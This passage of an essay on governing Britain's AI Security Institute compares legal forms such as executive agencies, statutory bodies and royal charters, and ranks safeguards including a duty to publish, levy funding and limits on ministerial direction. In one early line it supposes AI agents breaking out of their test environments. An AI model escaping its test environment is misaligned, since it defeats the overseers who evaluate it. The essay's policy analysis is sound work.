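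The American institute changed more. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He gave it new tasks, including assessing foreign rivals' AI systems and resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. By late 2026 it had not been abolished, but it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

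The United States also lost a reporting duty in 2025. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finished it. Congress had supplied the power, but only Biden's order had turned it into a duty on AI developers, so Trump could remove the duty without new legislation.

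Working without a statute does save time. In 2023 British ministers built their first testing team in four months. An Act drafted that summer might have listed AISI's subjects too narrowly to cover agents that break out of their test environments, and ministers would then have needed another Act to add them.

### Four legal forms

AISI could stay a unit of a ministry or become an executive agency, a statutory corporation or a chartered body. An executive agency is part of a department but has its own chief executive, accounts and published rules. A statutory corporation is a separate legal person that Parliament creates by Act. A recent example is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk scientific research. A chartered body is also a separate legal person, but the Crown creates it.

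| | Ministry unit | Executive agency | Statutory corporation | Chartered body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AISI | Medicines regulator | Ofcom, ARIA | BBC |
| Who creates it | A minister | A minister | Parliament | The King, on ministers' advice |
| Who appoints its leaders | The department | The department | Usually ministers and the board, under rules in the Act | Whoever the charter names, often ministers |
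| Who funds it | The department | The department, or fees under an Act | Grants, fees or a levy, as the Act allows | Grants, contracts or gifts; a levy needs an Act |
| Who can direct it | The minister, on anything | The minister, on almost anything | The minister, where the Act allows | The minister, where the charter, an agreement or an Act allows |
| How to abolish it | Announcement | Announcement | A new Act, or regulations if an Act permits them | Surrender, a procedure in the charter, or an Act |

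Becoming an executive agency would give AISI a clearer identity but hardly any protection against future governments. Public Health England was an executive agency when the Health Secretary announced its abolition in August 2020, during the pandemic. It closed 13 months later, and this did not require an Act of Parliament.

Statutory bodies usually last longer than non-statutory ones after a minister turns against them. The Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils, existed under an Act. A minister announced its abolition in August 2010, but Parliament didn't pass the Act to abolish it until 2014, and it closed in March 2015. Its defenders had more than four years to argue. The Commission shrank throughout, though, and its own auditors had moved to private firms by the end of 2012. An AI testing body under the same threat would probably lose its best people within months,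 because the companies it tests would hire them.

Most published plans for strengthening AISI ask for an Act of Parliament. A petition on Parliament's website, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), called for AISI to have legal authority to evaluate models before deployment. It had 15 signatures in that copy, and a petition needs 10,000 to get a government reply. Ministers could instead obtain a royal charter without finding time for a bill.

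### How ministers would obtain a charter

An organisation that wants a royal charter sends a petition and a draft charter to the Privy Council, a body of senior politicians and others that formally advises the King. Officials publish a notice so that anyone can object, and government departments comment on the draft. For a public body such as the BBC, ministers write the charter themselves and normally let both Houses debate it. The King then approves the charter at a short meeting with a few ministers, and officials attach the Great Seal.

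Changing a charter follows a similar route. Many charters let the organisation propose an amendment, which takes effect only if the Privy Council allows it, and in practice ministers decide. Privy Council officials therefore treat a charter as a form of government regulation. But the Crown generally can't alter or cancel a charter without the organisation's consent unless the charter reserved that power.

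A charter could make AISI a legal person with a board and stated purposes, such as testing advanced models and publishing the results. The institute could own its software, employ staff and sign agreements with developers, though developers could still refuse to let it test their models. Its board could refuse a minister's request to drop a finding, provided the charter gave ministers no power to insist.

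### Why a stop order needs an Act

James I issued proclamations that banned new buildings in and around London and the making of starch from wheat. The House of Commons complained, and in 1610 the King's council asked Sir Edward Coke, the Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, whether the King could do this. Coke consulted other judges, and their answer is known as the *Case of Proclamations*. They said that the King could not change the law or create a new offence by proclamation, and that he had only the powers the law allowed him.

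A royal charter rests on the Crown's own powers, so it cannot by itself impose legal duties on developers. If an AISI charter required developers to submit frontier models for testing and to obey orders to halt them, Anthropic could ignore an order without committing an offence, and AISI could not have a court enforce it. Nor would the charter protect an official who seized a model's weights, just as the minister's warrant did not protect the messengers in *Entick v Carrington*.

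British vets needed an Act as well as a royal charter to protect their title. The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons received its charter in 1844 and could examine people who wanted to join, but unqualified people could go on calling themselves veterinary surgeons until an Act of 1881 made that an offence. The BBC also relies on both. Its charter sets its mission, but people have to buy a television licence because the Communications Act 2003 makes it an offence to watch television without one.

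A charter can't impose a levy on developers either. Since the Bill of Rights of 1689, the Crown has needed Parliament's consent to raise money in this way.

A chartered AISI could bind developers by contract. A developer might promise early access and agree to pay damages if it broke that promise, and a court would enforce the agreement like any other contract. Such contracts would be firmer than today's arrangements, but developers could decline to sign or let them expire, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to stay out.

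### The press charter and its two-thirds lock

The best-known British attempt to protect a charter from politicians involved press regulation. After a scandal over journalists hacking phones, Lord Justice Leveson's inquiry recommended in 2012 that the press regulate itself through an independent body, and that a second body check whether the regulator met proper standards. The main political parties created the second body, the Press Recognition Panel, by royal charter because many politicians and publishers objected to a press law.

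Politicians repeatedly revised the rules for amending the charter during 2013. A February draft published by UK Parliament would have required written agreement from the leaders of the three largest parties and approval by two-thirds of those voting in each House. The version the parties agreed in March kept the two-thirds rule but dropped the leaders' veto. In late October, the government added a requirement that the board of the Press Recognition Panel agree unanimously, to reassure newspapers that feared political meddling (Boyle, 2013, *Government offers publishers final deal on Royal Charter*). According to the Panel, an amendment now needs that agreement and two-thirds majorities in the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish Parliament.

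Ministers advise the monarch on charters, so they might have ignored a requirement for Parliament's approval that appeared only in the charter. Parliament therefore passed section 96 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, which obliges ministers to meet any such requirement before they recommend a change (UK Government, *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, explanatory notes, 2013).

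Section 96 could protect an AISI charter too, on three conditions. The body must have received its charter after 1 March 2013, as any new body would. Its functions must relate to "the carrying on of an industry". Testing AI companies' models probably qualifies, but general research into AI risks might not, so the charter should list the testing of commercial models among the functions. The lock must also be in the charter on the day the King grants it, because section 96 would not apply if ministers added the lock later.

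The two-thirds rule is less demanding than it sounds, because it counts only members who vote. If 400 of the 650 MPs voted, 267 would be enough, which is 41 percent of the House. In a December 2013 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2013), an MP warned that large majorities are not as rare as the charter's drafters assumed, especially when a cause seems right. The Lords are a more serious obstacle. According to Hacked Off's *No, a Starmer “super-majority” would not give him the power to change* (2024), only 22 percent of eligible peers took the Labour whip just before the party's landslide. If every peer had voted, Labour would have needed about two votes from outside the party for each of its own.

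All of this restrains ministers but not Parliament. As the law professor Mark Elliott explained in *Leveson, the royal charter and entrenchment* (Public Law for Everyone, 2013), section 96 is an ordinary provision, so Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority, and ministers could then change the charter without a two-thirds vote. Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons could repeal it without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year. Elliott thought repeal would be politically difficult but legally possible.

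Parliament has already bypassed a different two-thirds rule. Under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, a Prime Minister normally needed the votes of two-thirds of all MPs, or 434, to call an early election. Boris Johnson failed three times to reach that number in autumn 2019. The day after the third failure, his government put a short bill through the Commons that set an election date and needed only an ordinary majority. It passed by 438 to 20 because Labour had dropped its opposition. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

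The press charter has survived, but the system around it has not worked as intended. IPSO, the regulator that most national newspapers joined, never applied for recognition. In 2013 Parliament passed a provision to push publishers towards a recognised regulator. Those who stayed out could have had to pay their opponents' legal costs even in cases they won. Ministers never brought the provision into force, and Parliament repealed it in May 2024. The charter still protects the Panel, but the Panel has very little to recognise. AISI could end up the same way if a charter protected the institute but a later government repealed the Act containing its right of access.

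### How four other bodies fared

The BBC's current charter expires on 31 December 2027, according to the UK Government consultation paper *Britain's story*. Without a new charter, the corporation would cease to exist even if no politician had decided to close it. In March 2026, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy announced that the next charter would be permanent, although the government would still review the BBC's funding and terms from time to time (Eastern Eye, *Lisa Nandy ends BBC's fight for survival with permanent royal charter*, 2026).

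In January 2022 ministers froze the BBC licence fee for two years, although the BBC's royal charter was in full force and prices were rising quickly. The Media Reform Coalition argues in *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control over* (2026) that permanence alone will not keep the BBC safe from ministers. A permanent AISI charter would have the same weakness if ministers still set the institute's budget.

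Seven research councils, which gave public money to scientists, also had royal charters. The oldest, the Medical Research Council, had held its charter since 1920. In April 2018 the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 replaced the councils with a single statutory body, UK Research and Innovation, whose committees keep their names. Many scientists had worried about political control, and Parliament wrote into the Act the principle that expert evaluation should decide which research proposals get money. The charters did not prevent the merger, but because it required an Act, scientists had a chance to win that protection.

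The Bank of England has had a royal charter since 1694, but its independence has depended on Acts of Parliament. In 1946 Parliament nationalised the Bank and gave the Treasury the power to direct it. In May 1997 the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, let the Bank set interest rates, and the Bank of England Act 1998 put the change into law. Under the Act, ministers set the inflation target and the Bank decides how to meet it. The Treasury can take back control in extreme economic circumstances, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. No government has used that power.

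ARIA is the closest model for a new scientific body. Ministers wanted to give it "long-term security" because high-risk research needs patience, according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021). Section 8 of UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) lets a minister dissolve ARIA by regulations, but only from February 2032, ten years after Parliament passed the Act. The minister must first consult ARIA, and both Houses must approve a draft of the regulations.

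Section 8 makes ARIA easier to abolish after 2032 than a statutory body with no such clause, because it lets a minister dissolve ARIA without a new Act. It adds no protection during the first ten years, since without it a minister would need a new Act to dissolve ARIA at any time. An Act for AISI would protect it better if it left out the dissolution power.

### What makes undoing costly

Since Parliament can repeal anything, an institute's legal form protects it only by making it slower, more difficult and more public to abolish or weaken it. A government that wants to abolish a statutory body has to draft a bill, find time for it, defend it in both Houses and perhaps wait a year if the Lords block it. Ministers with many other plans often decide that this isn't worth the effort.

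A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much statutory protection could matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a government wants to close AISI. If it can always do so by announcement, the institute has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.9 to the power of ten). If needing an Act defeats half the attempts, the chance rises to 60 percent. If the law and public opposition together defeat four in five, it rises to 82 percent. On these assumptions, a law is worth having even though a determined government could overturn it.

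Such a law protects an institute best against neglect, reorganisation and passing irritation. These are probably more common than a government with a large majority and a strong wish to act, against which the law offers the least protection.

Investors also help protect the Bank of England's independence, because they would probably charge a government more to borrow as soon as it took back control of interest rates. Markets would not react that way if a government weakened AISI. Parliament could partly make up for this by making other institutions rely on AISI's tests. If Ofcom, the medicines regulator and several foreign governments used its results, closing it would disrupt their work, and they would complain to ministers.

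Statutes are usually harder to repeal in the United States. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to proceed, and they also need the House's approval and the president's signature. These requirements would protect the American centre if Congress wrote it into law, but they make such a law harder to pass. A president who disliked the centre could still leave its leadership vacant and ask Congress for less money.

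### Four safeguards in order of value

The contents of an Act or charter matter as much as the choice between them. The most useful safeguards are those that would have made the most difference in cases like these.

**A duty to publish** comes first, because the main protection is the political damage that interference would cause, and people can't object to interference they don't know about. At almost no cost, an Act could require AISI to publish, within a fixed time, which models it asked to test, which it received and when, and its main findings. AISI itself, rather than the press, would then have told the public about its exclusion from Mythos 5.1. If AISI stayed silent as the American centre did, it would be breaking the law, and someone could ask a court to order publication.

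A duty to publish would need an exception for dangerous material, such as a working method for making a pathogen, and ministers could stretch that exception to hide embarrassing results. The Act could let AISI's board, rather than a minister, decide what to withhold, and require it to send the full version to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which already handles classified material. ARIA is a poor model here because Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act.

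**Secure funding** comes next, because ministers can ruin an institute by cutting its budget without touching its legal status. According to Mint, AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, which would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. But Parliament votes money annually, so the Treasury can reopen a multi-year budget. A levy is more secure because it doesn't compete with hospitals for money each year. Banks have paid for much of the Bank of England's policy work through a levy since 2024. If frontier developers earned £4 billion a year in Britain, a levy of 2 percent would raise £80 million.

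The press charter shows the risk of funding a body through voluntary fees. Burrell's *Press regulation* printed the charter's final draft, under which the Treasury would pay for the first three years and the Panel would then charge the regulators that sought recognition. Since IPSO never applied, the Panel had hardly anyone to charge. To avoid this, Parliament would have to make an AISI levy compulsory. It would also have to set a minimum rate in the Act, or a minister could cut the rate to zero.

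**Limits on ministerial direction** would protect AISI less than they seem to, because AISI works on security. Ministers can direct ARIA only where they consider it necessary or expedient for national security. That exception is narrow for a research funder, but it would cover nearly everything AISI does. The BBC had a similar problem in October 1988, when the Home Secretary used a clause in its agreement with the government to ban it from broadcasting the voices of Sinn Féin and other Northern Irish groups. The ban lasted almost six years.

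A better rule for AISI would follow the Bank of England's arrangement. Ministers could tell the institute which risks to examine, but not what to conclude or whether to report its findings. They would have to give any direction in writing, with a copy to Parliament.

**Fixed terms** are the weakest of the four, though worth including. Members of the Press Recognition Panel's board serve five years, and only a unanimous vote of their colleagues can remove them. ARIA's chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years, but the Secretary of State appoints its chair and can remove non-executive members on any grounds "the Secretary of State considers appropriate". A long term also gives no protection against a conflict of interest. In the September letter published by the House of Commons, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford intended to remain ARIA's chair after taking his job at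 Anthropic, and asked Narayan when a conflict becomes too serious to manage by standing aside from some decisions. An AISI Act should settle this in advance by barring anyone who works for a developer from the institute's board.

Even strict rules on removal depend on the courts. American law allows a president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for reasons such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed two in March 2025 without claiming any such reason, and in September the Supreme Court let one of the dismissals stand while it considered the case.

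### The objection to binding later governments

Some MPs objected in principle to the press charter's two-thirds lock. In the Commons on 18 March 2013, one Conservative complained that the House does things "by 50% plus one", and another that it "cannot bind its successors" (Parallel Parliament, 2013). If voters elect a party that promised to abolish AISI, it is hard to see why a rule from an earlier Parliament should stop it. A government could also use a lock to preserve its own bad ideas. Index on Censorship feared that the two-thirds rule would be abused in future (*Index responds to Leveson Royal Charter*, 2013).

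The objection is stronger for AI because today's rules will probably become outdated. If Parliament had defined a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required a two-thirds vote to change it, a third of either House could keep an obsolete threshold in force. Companies that benefited from it would have an incentive to lobby that third.

The lock binds only ministers, which answers much of this objection. A newly elected government could still abolish AISI by winning an open vote in Parliament, and requiring that vote is hardly undemocratic. In the same day's debate, supporters of the press charter defended its lock on the modest ground that they wanted to make the charter "difficult to change" (Parallel Parliament, 2013).

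Parliament has more justification for making it hard to repeal a rule that AISI must publish its findings than a rule that no model may launch without approval. Publication gives voters information they need to judge a government's AI policy without committing later governments to any view of AI. Ministers could read the results, ignore them and defend that choice at an election. An approval rule would commit them to a particular policy.

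These replies only partly answer the objection. Parliamentary time is scarce, and a government with a small majority may be unable to repeal a law that most voters dislike. The people who run a protected institute also have influence without being elected, and they will sometimes be wrong.

Parliament could reduce both problems by protecting only a few things. It could put AISI's existence, duty to publish, levy and appointment rules in the Act itself, so that ministers would need another Act to change them. Ministers could update the threshold for a frontier model and the list of risks, whether to tighten or relax the rules, through regulations approved by both Houses. The Act could also require a review and debate every five years, in which AISI would have to show that its testing was still worth the money. AISI would continue if Parliament did nothing, whereas the BBC risks disappearing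 if nobody renews its charter in time.
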